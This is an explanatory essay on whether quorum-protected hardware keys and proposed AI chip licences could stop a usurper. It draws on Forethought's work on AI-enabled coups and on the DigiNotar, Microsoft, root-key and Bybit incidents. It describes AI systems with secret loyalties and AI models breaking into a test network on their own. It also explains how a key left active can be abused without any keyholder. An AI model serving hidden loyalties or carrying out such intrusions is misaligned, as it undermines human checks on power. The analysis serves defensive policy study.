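# Hardware Keys and AI Chip Licences: Can They Be Seized Without Recruiting Their Keyholders?

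## What hardware keys do and why the number of people behind them matters

Hardware keys are physical devices that prevent a computer from carrying out an action unless particular people consent. Banks use them to authorise payments, certificate companies use them to vouch for websites, and armed forces put similar locks on nuclear weapons. Researchers have proposed adding such a lock to the specialised chips that train and run AI models, so that nobody could use a large stock of chips without a regulator's agreement. Would these locks stop someone trying to take power illegitimately? In particular, would that person have to persuade the keyholders?

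In a hypothetical data centre, ten thousand AI chips run only with a current licence, a permission digitally signed by a government regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design along these lines. A small group planning to overthrow the government controls the building and wants to use the chips. But the licences are about to expire, and the regulator's rules require three of its five authorised officials, each with a smart card, to approve new ones. The group could try to persuade three officials to commit treason, but that is slow, and any of them might go to the police. It could also get the chips running by stealing the cards, threatening the officials, or getting a friendly minister to appoint a new head of the regulator who orders the licences issued.

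Chip licences are still a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says governments "may wish" to adopt them. The US Chip Security Act concerns checking where chips are, and Congress was still considering it in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These designs are also meant to stop someone other than a usurper (a person or small group trying to take or keep power illegitimately). Petrie wrote mainly about export controls, so the person to stop is a chip owner without approval, such as a smuggler, and the regulator is assumed to be on the right side. A usurper may be the regulator's own superior.

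### Keys, signatures and the people who hold them

A private key is a secret number paired with a public key that its owner can give to everyone. Anyone who has the private key can compute a signature on a message. The public key lets anyone check that signature but not produce another.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the asymmetry. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message, so the signature is valid. A forger who wants to sign the message "5" needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. With numbers this small, trial and error soon finds 14. Real RSA keys have six hundred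 digits or more, which makes trial and error hopeless.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key, but not who used it or whether they did so willingly. Most of the problems with these locks arise because a chip that checks signatures cannot distinguish an official's free decision from the use of a stolen card or a signature made under threat.

Since everything depends on the secret number, organisations that sign important things keep it in a hardware security module, or HSM. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines this as a physical computing device that safeguards keys and does the cryptographic work. Some of its definitions add that the device should resist intrusion and show signs of tampering. The Australian government's entry, *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, lists public key infrastructure (the system of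 certificates behind secure websites), digital identity and payments as common uses. When a bank signs a payment order, the order goes into the module and a signature comes out, while the key stays inside. This makes the key hard to copy, but someone who can get the module to accept requests has less need to copy it, since the module will sign for them as long as their access lasts.

Access usually depends on a token, a physical object that its holder must present, such as a smart card or the bank card a customer puts into a cash machine. The keyholders are the people whose token, code or approval the system needs before anyone can use the key. A quorum is a rule about how many of them must act together. It is written "k of n", so under a 3-of-5 rule any three of five keyholders can sign. The rule leaves two to spare because people fall ill and lose things. But this also lets a usurper go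 to another keyholder if one refuses on principle, so blocking a signature takes three refusals.

The issuing authority creates the keys, hands out the cards, and decides who gets a new one when a keyholder retires. Its power is easy to overlook because the work is routine, but like the office desk that replaces lost badges, it can issue a credential in anyone's name. For chip licences, the issuing authority would be the regulator. Petrie leaves open which organisation that should be, though he advises against the chip manufacturers because they have a conflict of interest.

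Revocation is a decision by those who rely on a key to stop accepting it. When a bank cancels a stolen card, for example, shops' terminals refuse it even though the card itself is unchanged. Petrie's regulator has a related power over chip owners, because it can decline to issue new licences and let the old ones run down. Revoking the regulator's own key after a theft is harder. In Petrie's design, the public key that each chip checks against is stored in its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip. Somebody would therefore have to install new firmware on the chips, and in the scene above the usurper controls the building.

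### Why helpers matter to a seizure of power

The reason to care how many people are behind a lock comes from a paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. AI systems that outperform human experts and can control robots could do the same jobs, and a leader who had them built to obey one person would no longer need anyone's cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways that AI could concentrate power.

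The premise that coups need many people holds best in a weaker form, in which a few people have to act and a great many have to go along. Sixty troops deposed President Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures that Forethought takes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Such plotters need everyone else to stay out of it, whether from fear of bloodshed, intimidation, inertia or confusion about what is happening, and afterwards they need clerks and workers to turn up as usual. Machines loyal to the plotters would reduce both the number of people who have to act and the number who have to go along.

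Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. AI systems in the army or the government could be openly loyal to one leader. They could instead be secretly loyal to someone, most plausibly an executive of the company that built them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. All three require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and the first two also require institutions to use such systems.

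If machines take away the need for human hands, a lock can put back a need for human consent. Soldiers' ability to refuse came with the job and nobody had to design it, whereas a quorum creates that ability on purpose. Several of the mitigations that Forethought proposes work in this way, which is to say that they rest on access controls:

- Inside AI companies, sensitive changes to a model would need permission from more than one person. Separate teams would write the rules for a model's behaviour, prepare the training data and run the training, so that no single team could slip in a secret loyalty. These controls should bind senior executives too, and few people should be able to reach versions of a model without guardrails.
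- Research that could serve good or bad ends would need sign-off from several individuals, and from more of them when it uses a lot of computing power.
- Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons would take effect only after several people had approved them, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful ones. The weapons would also have a remote off-switch under human control that does not depend on the AI's own judgement.

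Many of the programme's other recommendations would be useful even if nobody held a key. These include training models to follow the law, auditing them for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and publishing what the systems can do. Another, sharing powerful capabilities widely, is in tension with access control. A lock that shuts out ordinary employees but exempts the chief executive would make exclusive access worse, and Forethought expects chief executives to demand that exemption, citing productivity or legal liability.

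Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It answers partly that no one person can remove some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI supplier, and partly that other powerful people would defend the rest. This answer is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the government could rescind it at any time. The same piece calls for multi-party authorisation and for limits on how much autonomous force one human can command. If those rules were issued as another directive, they would be just as easy to cancel.

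### Recruiting a keyholder and seizing a key

There are two broad ways to get past a lock that depends on people. Recruitment means gaining a keyholder's knowing and willing help, and seizure means gaining the use of the key without that help. Petrie touches on both in discussing the manufacturer's private key, which signs the firmware that a chip will accept. An attacker could steal that key, which is seizure, or get an employee to introduce a backdoor, which is recruitment. Either way, the chips end up running the attacker's software.

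A usurper may steal the tokens or break into the system that sends requests to the module. The usurper may also deceive a keyholder, for example by getting an official to sign a batch of licences in the belief that they are for a hospital's research computers. This is not recruitment, because the official is willing but does not know what the help is for. A coerced keyholder knows what the help is for but is unwilling. A usurper who controls the issuing authority can also appoint new keyholders, or instruct the existing ones through what looks like an ordinary chain of command. This case is harder to distinguish from recruitment, since an official who obeys a dubious order may be frightened, deceived, or quietly in favour. A milder form of seizure requires no order. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose control of their computing systems, describes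 officials whose signatures are genuine but decide very little, because the machines and their operators determine which policies are feasible.

The coup argument depends on how many willing helpers the usurper must find beyond the group he already has. Seizure also takes people, since somebody has to enter the building or guard a frightened official. But these people may already be loyal to the usurper, in which case they don't add to the count, and AI systems could do part of the work, especially hacking and forging documents. A new accomplice, such as a hired burglar, does add to the count but is still much easier to find than a cooperative keyholder. The usurper can choose anyone with the right skills and need not explain what the job is for, whereas there are few keyholders, and somebody else chose them, ideally for their reliability.

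Only keyholders who help the usurper willingly count as recruits, not those who are kidnapped or robbed, because the protection in Forethought's argument comes from people who can refuse or warn others. Each time the usurper approaches a possible recruit, that person may refuse and leak the plan before anything has happened. A keyholder whose key is stolen has no chance to refuse, but may well be able to raise the alarm afterwards. The outcome then depends largely on how quickly someone can revoke the key.

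This is why the number of keyholders can be a poor guide to the strength of a lock. Even if all five officials in the opening scene must approve each licence, the usurper may not have to persuade five people. If the officials keep their cards in the same office safe, a thief only has to break into one building. If they all report to one director who can replace them the same day, a head of government only has to command that director. Petrie suggests protecting the regulator's key by requiring several regulators, or two thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence, and adds that this is more than a technical decision because it depends on which organisations regulate chips. The choice of organisations matters because anyone who controls a minister can direct all the agencies under that minister, even if there are six of them.

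*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly argues that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can disable every path to recovery. It frames this as a "hitting-set" question, where a hitting set is a collection that contains at least one item from each of several lists. For example, a country might have three ways to recover from a stolen key: the regulator issues new keys, the manufacturer sends out new firmware, or a court orders the data centre to shut down. Each way has its own list of people who could block it. If the same security minister is on all three lists, that minister alone is a hitting set and can prevent recovery, however many keyholders the original lock had.

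The answer also depends on who the usurper is. Forethought thinks the most likely candidates are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A head of state may already command the body that issues the licences. A general has soldiers who can surround a building, but no say over appointments at a civilian regulator. The head of an AI company may have the chips and the engineers but still need an outside signature, which they would have to steal or obtain with a false application. The same 3-of-5 lock could therefore be nearly worthless against the head of state but a serious obstacle to the company head.

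A lock may still be worth having even if a usurper can seize it. Forethought suggests that many leaders would be opportunists, who would try for power only if they found the means within easy reach. Breaking into a vault or sacking a regulator is a visible step that commits the person who takes it. Some would stop at that point, even if they could go on without any keyholder's help.

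## How a security module guards a key, and how its use can be stolen

An intruder who controls a computer connected to a hardware security module can obtain signatures from the module without copying its key, provided the key is active at the time. In 2011 an intruder did this at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites and for the Dutch government's online services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the case, and its findings are public.

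### From generation to backup

A security module starts by collecting random numbers from a physical source such as electrical noise. It uses them to compute a private key and the matching public key, and gives out only the public key. No employee ever sees the private key, so nobody can write it down, sell it or reveal it under threat.

Someone has to activate the key before the module will sign anything. At DigiNotar, an authorised employee did this by putting a smart card into the module and entering a PIN, according to *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). The organisation decides how long the key stays active. It can have the keyholder fetch the card for each batch of work or leave the card in the module for months.

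While the key is active, a connected server sends requests to the module. A request usually contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the document, and the module returns a signature on that fingerprint. The module can check that the request comes from an approved machine and has the right format, but not whether the document is truthful or whether anyone has read it. Often it never receives the document. Automatic signing suits organisations that sign in bulk, since a bank or certificate company may need thousands of signatures a day and can't send an employee to the module for each one.

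The module also has to protect its keys from someone who steals it. Better models have sensors that detect drilling, an opened case, or abnormal temperatures and voltages, and they respond by erasing their keys, so a thief who tries to open the module doesn't get them.

A device that erases its keys when disturbed will occasionally do so by accident, so organisations keep backups. The module exports only an encrypted copy of the key, which can be decrypted only by another suitable module with the right cards. DigiNotar, for example, had a second site with its own module and seven standby servers. Backups weaken the physical protection somewhat, because a thief with the encrypted copy, a compatible module and the necessary cards could set up a duplicate elsewhere. Many organisations therefore divide the backup cards among several people.

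### What a security level certifies

Buyers cannot easily test any of this, so they rely on certificates. The main standard is FIPS 140-3, which the US government requires for cryptographic modules its agencies use. Independent laboratories test each product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart then validate it at one of four levels. The table gives the main requirements each level adds for a hardware device.

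| Level | What the module must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly, and ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and a check that the operator has the right role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, erasure of unprotected keys when someone opens it, and a check on each operator's individual identity |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and at least two proofs of an operator's identity |

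A certificate at any of these levels covers only the module, not the customer's servers, the network that connects them, or what the customer's staff do with their cards. Level 3 requires the module to identify the person who activates a key, but that person need not approve each signature. A compromised server could therefore get signatures from a Level 4 module as easily as from a Level 1 module, if the key was active and the server had permission to use it.

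### Stealing a key and stealing its use

Suppose a company's post room has a franking machine, which prints postage on envelopes, bolted to the floor. A thief cannot take the machine. But if the clerk switches it on each morning and franks whatever is in the tray, the thief only has to slip some letters into the tray. The post office will deliver them, even though the clerk has done nothing disloyal.

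Someone who steals a private key can sign anything, anywhere, until those who rely on the key revoke it. The owner may not notice, because the thief signs on another computer. An intruder who steals only the use of a key needs continued access to the owner's systems, may leave traces there, and can no longer sign once the owner shuts them out.

However, the signatures that the intruder has already obtained remain valid. The damage depends on what they authorise. A stolen signature on a payment order moves one sum of money, but a stolen signature on a two-year certificate lets the thief use that certificate for two years. An organisation can limit the damage by signing only short-lived documents, but it then has to sign more often, which is a reason to leave the key active all the time.

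### The break-in at DigiNotar

A website's certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Browsers accept it if a company on their built-in list signed it, and DigiNotar was on the lists of the major browsers. Anyone who could get DigiNotar's signature on a false certificate for Google could pose as Google to almost any browser.

On paper, getting a certificate signed required several people to cooperate. Anyone walking to the module had to pass through an electronic door from the public area, then a pair of interlocking doors with a separate card system, and finally a hand-recognition device with a PIN. Two people had to approve each customer's request (a "four-eyes" check). An employee in a separate room then sent the approved request to one of DigiNotar's certificate servers, whose software had it signed automatically.

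All the human checks on an ordinary request took place before it reached the certificate server, and the approval was a mark in a database. A request that originated on the certificate server bypassed the two approvers and the hand reader, and the module could not distinguish it from an approved one.

The intruder broke into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 through two public web servers running outdated software with known flaws. DigiNotar had divided the network into 24 segments and kept the certificate servers in the most protected one, but its firewall allowed many exceptions. By 1 July the intruder had reached that segment and was using administrator rights there. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers.

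The first suspicious signing attempts came on 2 July. The first known rogue certificate, in Google's name, followed on 10 July, and by midnight the servers had produced 283. Two more batches of 124 each brought the total to 531, although DigiNotar described the last batch as a copy of the one before. The true total may be higher, because the intruder had deleted records. The investigators found log entries but no certificates for 198 of the 531.

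### How the keys came to be active

The intruder could not have used the servers to sign the rogue certificates unless the keys were active, so somebody must have activated them. The best evidence about this comes from the signed lists of cancelled certificates that certificate companies regularly publish. DigiNotar's servers produced many of these lists automatically, and each needed a signature from the module, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues inferred that the keys used to sign them were always active. DigiNotar used separate keys for different groups of customers, and the intruder obtained certificates under six of its issuing names. At least five of the six appear among the names for which the servers produced lists automatically. Producing the lists automatically had thus kept those keys available to the intruder.

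Eight days passed between the first attempts and the first rogue certificate, probably because the intruder was still learning how to use the software rather than waiting for somebody to insert a card. Based on the logs, someone appears to have reissued old certificate requests as an experiment between 7 and 9 July, outside office hours, so at least some keys were already signing.

Fox-IT could not establish who had activated each key, or when. DigiNotar had no record of when employees inserted or removed the cards. The module kept its own log only briefly and lost it whenever someone switched the device off, which had happened before Fox-IT arrived. The manufacturer recommended copying the log to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so. The certificate servers also kept logs, but the intruder controlled those servers, so a lack of suspicious entries did not prove that the keys had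 not been misused.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues could clear only one of the keys that DigiNotar managed, the key for certificates used in shop card payments. The intruder had broken into its server too, but the server's log showed no activity during the break-in, and DigiNotar said that the smart card had been in a vault throughout. The vault claim rests on the company's word, but the case suggests that a smart card can be a real obstacle to a remote intruder if its holder takes it out of the machine.

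Taking the card out does not remove the danger entirely. The Fox-IT team pointed out that an intruder could leave instructions on a compromised server and wait until a keyholder next activated the key for ordinary work. The server would then submit the rogue requests along with the legitimate ones, and the keyholder would have helped the intruder without knowing it.

No DigiNotar keyholder is known to have helped the intruder. The outdated web software, a database password that DigiNotar had left in a file on a web server, and a weak administrator's password largely explain the break-in. With so many records missing, nobody can rule out an accomplice, but the intruder did not need one because the keyholders had already activated the keys for legitimate business.

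It is also unclear how many people carried out the attack, since Fox-IT's word "intruder" could mean one person or several. Several traces pointed to Iran. A message on one server contained the same phrase that an attacker had left in March 2011 at Comodo, another certificate company. As far as the available evidence shows, the attack got past two approvers, a guarded room and a set of smart cards without anyone being recruited.

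### How revocation ended the attack

DigiNotar discovered the rogue certificates on 19 July, after its staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's office records. It began revoking the ones it found, hired a security firm, and by the end of July believed it had contained the incident. But it had missed the most important one, a certificate covering all of Google's sites. DigiNotar could not revoke this certificate because it did not know it had signed it, and the serial number survived only in a deleted file.

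During August an attacker used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Checks on the false certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, a rough guide to the number of victims, and 95% of the addresses were in Iran. The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a browser warning on a Google help forum. Ordinary signature checking would not have caught the certificate, because the signature was genuine. Google's Chrome browser rejected it because of an additional check on certificates for Google's sites.

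DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on 29 August. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, it stopped vouching for any certificate that was not on a list of known good ones. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. From then on, updated browsers rejected DigiNotar's certificates regardless of what the module signed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

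The browser makers could act because they did not need DigiNotar's consent and could send updates directly to their users. They acted within about a week of the public warning, but almost eight weeks after the first rogue certificate. DigiNotar was partly to blame for that delay. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised the company for failing to report the attack immediately to its customers and the authorities.

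Revocation was also slow where people depended on the certificates. The Dutch state used them for services such as vehicle and property registration, and DigiNotar revoked the last of its government certificates only on 28 September, more than three weeks after the government had withdrawn its trust. The tax administration took extra precautions, accepted the remaining risk and kept some certificates in use even after most of the others had gone in November. Someone who steals the use of a key that many people need may therefore have some time before those people can stop accepting it without too much disruption.

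### The Microsoft key of 2023

A 2024 report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major computer break-ins, described a 2023 case in which intruders had the signing key itself. The intruders, a group that the board linked to China, had obtained a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign proofs of login for its consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, the company's systems also accepted the key for business and government email accounts. The group forged proofs of login and read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary.

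Here the intruders did not have to stay inside Microsoft's systems to sign, and Microsoft had no suspicious signing requests to notice. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 from unusual activity in its own email records. Microsoft then blocked and replaced the key. It never established how or when the group had obtained the key, so an insider's help cannot be ruled out, though no evidence of it has emerged.

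Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in 2021, but it was still in service because Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after the manual process for doing so caused a major outage. Microsoft later moved keys of this kind into hardware security modules, which makes stealing the key itself much harder. An intruder who controls a server that may request signatures could still obtain fraudulent ones without taking the key, as the intruder did at DigiNotar.

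### What AI does to the labour of remote theft

Remote theft has always required someone skilled at breaking into networks, but AI systems can now do much of this work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of two OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Both models took control of their target in every completed run, without human help. The designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one.

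GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), citing the AI Security Institute's technical report, says the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Progress had been quick. In April, the first model to finish one of the institute's smaller and weakly defended networks had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

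Several conditions made the test easier than a real break-in. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching for intruders, and the institute had switched off a Windows password protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. However, Thesis9 notes that the institute regards the results as a minimum, and Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

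The institute also tested the models without the safeguards that limit how much OpenAI's public versions help with hacking. Outsiders would have more trouble getting a model without safeguards than some of the most likely usurpers would. The head of an AI company might be able to order staff to run one, and a government might obtain access for its security services.

The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the company's research division. DigiNotar's intruder had reached a similar position by 1 July, two weeks after the first break-in, and from there needed only an active key. The models' results suggest that a usurper with access to such a model could attempt the network part of a theft with very few people, perhaps one, and for less than the price of a plane ticket. However, the institute's test did not involve a security module, and the two networks are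 too different to compare the speed of the attacks directly.

Criminals are already using weaker tools in this way. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said AI had made attacks faster and cheaper, but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. DigiNotar's outdated web software would have been an example, and better maintenance would fix many such weaknesses. If the smart card is in a vault, even a very capable AI intruder has to wait for a keyholder to bring it out, or the usurper has to send somebody to get it.

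## Dividing a key among several holders

At DigiNotar, one employee with a smart card and a PIN could activate a key. To avoid trusting one person that far, an organisation can require a quorum. It can split the secret number among the keyholders, set a security module to require several cards, or give each keyholder a separate key and have the recipient count the signatures. All three methods can enforce the same 3-of-5 rule, but they differ in whether the complete key ever exists in one place, which determines what a thief can take.

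### Splitting the secret number

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a number into shares so that any k shares reveal it but fewer reveal nothing about it. In the simplest case, the method works because two points fix a straight line, while countless lines pass through a single point. To share a secret number among three people so that any two can recover it, the owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point elsewhere on it.

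Take the number 7, the private key in the toy RSA example. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates the height of the line one, two and three steps from the start, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

- Ann, at step 1, gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Ben, at step 2, gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- Carla, at step 3, gets 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

If Ben and Carla meet, they can see that the line rises by 3 at each step. Going back two steps from Ben's 2 gives −4, and adding 11 to return to the range from 0 to 10 gives 7, the secret. Ann cannot do this alone. Her 10 would fit a secret of 0 with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible secrets. Since the owner picked the slope at random, her share makes none of them more likely than the others, and a faster computer would not help her.

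Real schemes use numbers with hundreds of digits. To require three people instead of two, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, the owner hides the secret s in the formula s + a₁x + a₂x² + … with k − 1 random coefficients. Any k points are then enough to solve for s.

The complete key exists in one place while the owner splits it, and again when the holders reassemble it. Anyone who controls the computer used for either step can copy the key and no longer needs the holders. A thief who photographs k shares can also rebuild the key, and the holders may not notice because they still have their shares. To remove a holder, the owner can split the same key into new shares, but the old shares can still be combined with one another, so k former holders could recover the key years later unless the owner has changed it. These weaknesses matter less for a backup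 key, which the holders may never have to reassemble.

### Cards that unlock a module

An organisation can instead keep the key whole inside a hardware security module and set the module to work only after k people have inserted their cards. The module and all its backups always contain the whole key, which the cardholders never have. A thief therefore needs one module and k cards, which may all be in the same building.

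The module usually counts the cards when it activates the key, not each time it signs. If three officials insert their cards in the morning and leave the module running, an intruder on the connected server can sign with the key that afternoon, as the intruder at DigiNotar did, no matter how many officials were needed to activate it. The module's administrators can usually enrol new cards as well. This allows a dismissed holder to be replaced, but it also means that a usurper may need only the administrators.

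### Separate signatures that the recipient counts

Under the remaining arrangement, each of the n holders has a different private key, and the recipient accepts a message only if it carries valid signatures from k of them. A thief has to steal k keys from k places, which can be in different countries.

*Strong Federations* (Dilley, Poelstra and colleagues, 2016) describes such a system for moving bitcoin between separate ledgers. Each member runs a server with its own security module, and the servers are in different places under different legal systems. An attacker who completely controls one or two members gains nothing as long as enough of the others are intact. However, if too many modules detect tampering and delete their keys, the whole network stops.

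Choosing k involves a trade-off between safety and availability. If n − k + 1 members are missing or refuse, nobody can sign anything, so four absences stop a 5-of-8 system and three stop a 6-of-8 system. But a higher k gives better protection against dishonest members who get the others to sign conflicting versions of the ledger. Suppose two of eight members are dishonest under a 5-of-8 rule. They show one version to three honest members and a conflicting version to the other three, and sign both themselves, so each version has five valid signatures. Any two groups of k members share at least 2k − n people, and the attack works if everyone in the overlap is dishonest. As Dilley and colleagues calculate, 5-of-8 is therefore safe against only one dishonest member, while 6-of-8 is safe against three. The attack can succeed with fewer than k dishonest members because honest members unknowingly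 supply the other signatures.

The recipient's software contains the counting rule, so anyone who can replace that software can reduce k to one or zero. For an AI chip, that would be whoever controls the firmware key.

### The key to the internet's directory

The best-documented quorum in civilian use protects the Domain Name System, the directory that computers use to find websites by name. Its top page, the root zone, lists where to look up names ending in .com, .org and so on. Forged pages could send people to false sites, so the directory's pages carry signatures, and software that checks them starts from a single public key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the matching private key through an affiliate that publishes as IANA. IANA uses this root key to vouch for another key, which the US company Verisign uses to sign the root zone.

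IANA does this at ceremonies, normally every three months, in either El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. Both sites have the main equipment, and Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, calls the duplicate a complete replica. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles, and nobody may have more than one.

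| Role | How many must attend | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | The safe room, together with the witness |
| Internal witness | 1 | The safe room, together with the administrator |
| Safe controllers | 2, one from each of two pairs | The safes that hold the modules and the activation cards |
| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | Metal keys to the deposit boxes where the cards are |

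IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the crypto officers to come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. ICANN and its affiliate fill the other four places from their own staff and contractors. The officers must stay for as long as the module is active, and IANA shuts it down afterwards, so an intruder could not find the key already active between ceremonies, as the intruder at DigiNotar did. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days, and IANA normally may not prepare one that expires more than 180 days ahead.

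Secret sharing protects the backups. Each site stores encrypted copies of the root key in the same safe as its modules, and IANA has split the number that decrypts them among seven other outsiders, the recovery key share holders. Any five can reassemble it. They keep their shares away from the sites and must prove once a year that they still have them. An administrator, a witness and a safe controller must also take part to retrieve the encrypted copies, so recovery needs eight people, none of them a crypto officer. A thief with five shares and a backup would therefore not need the three crypto officers.

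### What the seven people protect against

One or two dishonest officers can do nothing with the root key. IANA says it chose the combinations so that, if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million.

At least three of the seven officers who activate a module will be dishonest about 1 time in 270. Both pairs of safe controllers will include a dishonest member about 1 time in 105. If there is only one possible administrator and one possible witness, both will be dishonest 1 time in 400. The chance of all three happening together is the product of these, about 1 in 11 million.

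Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one person's dishonesty doesn't make anyone else's more likely. That assumption may be reasonable for bribery, but four of the seven work for the same organisation. If its managers could direct all four, the officers would be the only remaining protection, and the figure would rise to about 1 in 270. Even that figure assumes that nobody except an officer opens the deposit boxes.

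On 11 February 2020, the day before a key-signing ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found a fault that blocked access to one of the safes. IANA said the contents were not at risk (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). The repair began that Friday, and a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). On Saturday Davies (2020), who runs IANA, announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start within hours.

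ICANN had invited this locksmith. An ordinary burglar would have had to evade cameras, access logs and the police for two days. For a government that already controlled the police, the main obstacle would be the time the work takes. Everything needed to activate a module is inside the building, since the officers take home only their metal keys. The PIN adds almost no protection, because IANA uses the same one for every card and prints it in its public policy. Someone who held the building and could open the safes and boxes would not have to persuade, or even identify, any of the seven officers.

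Two months later ICANN itself held a ceremony without the officers. The pandemic had made travel impossible, and without new signatures, checks on the directory would have started to fail in July, as Domain Incite (2020) explained. Four community representatives therefore sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN, whose staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN's board approved the plan, and the staff prepared nine months' worth of signatures instead of three.

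The representatives had agreed to this, so nobody seized anything. But the deposit boxes opened as they would have for their owners, or for someone who had robbed the owners. The episode also shows that ICANN can change the procedure when it needs to. A committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate controls the practice statement and can make urgent security changes that take effect on publication.

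The root key's strongest protection against an open seizure is probably that people would notice. ICANN publishes the script of each ceremony and streams the event live, and the policy specifically calls *undetected* theft or use of the key completely unacceptable. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) treats the theft of equipment from a site as a compromise of the key, which calls for a replacement. Replacing the key takes time because software all over the world has to obtain the new public key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, describes a planned replacement as a multi-year process, due to finish in October 2026. An emergency replacement would presumably be faster and more disruptive.

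Both sites are in the United States, so the modules are subject to US law and within reach of US police and soldiers, even though the officers and share holders can live anywhere. The quorum was designed to protect against dishonest insiders, and it does that well. The root key's protection from the host government depends on physical barriers, the government's own restraint, and everyone else's willingness to switch to a new key.

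### Three genuine approvals at Bybit

Storing the keys in separate buildings, as Dilley and colleagues recommend, prevents an attacker from seizing them all in one place. But if the keyholders all rely on the same source of information, as they did at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, an attacker could still deceive them all by corrupting that source.

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, a digital currency, in a wallet that required signatures from three of six keyholders. On 21 February 2025, three of them approved what looked like a routine transfer. The transaction actually changed the program that governed the wallet and gave thieves complete control. The thieves emptied the wallet within 13 updates of the currency's public ledger (less than three minutes), according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025).

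The Bybit hackers stole more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency, including 401,347 ether. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then. The FBI's public notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), puts the figure at about $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to North Korean hackers whose activity the bureau calls "TraderTraitor".

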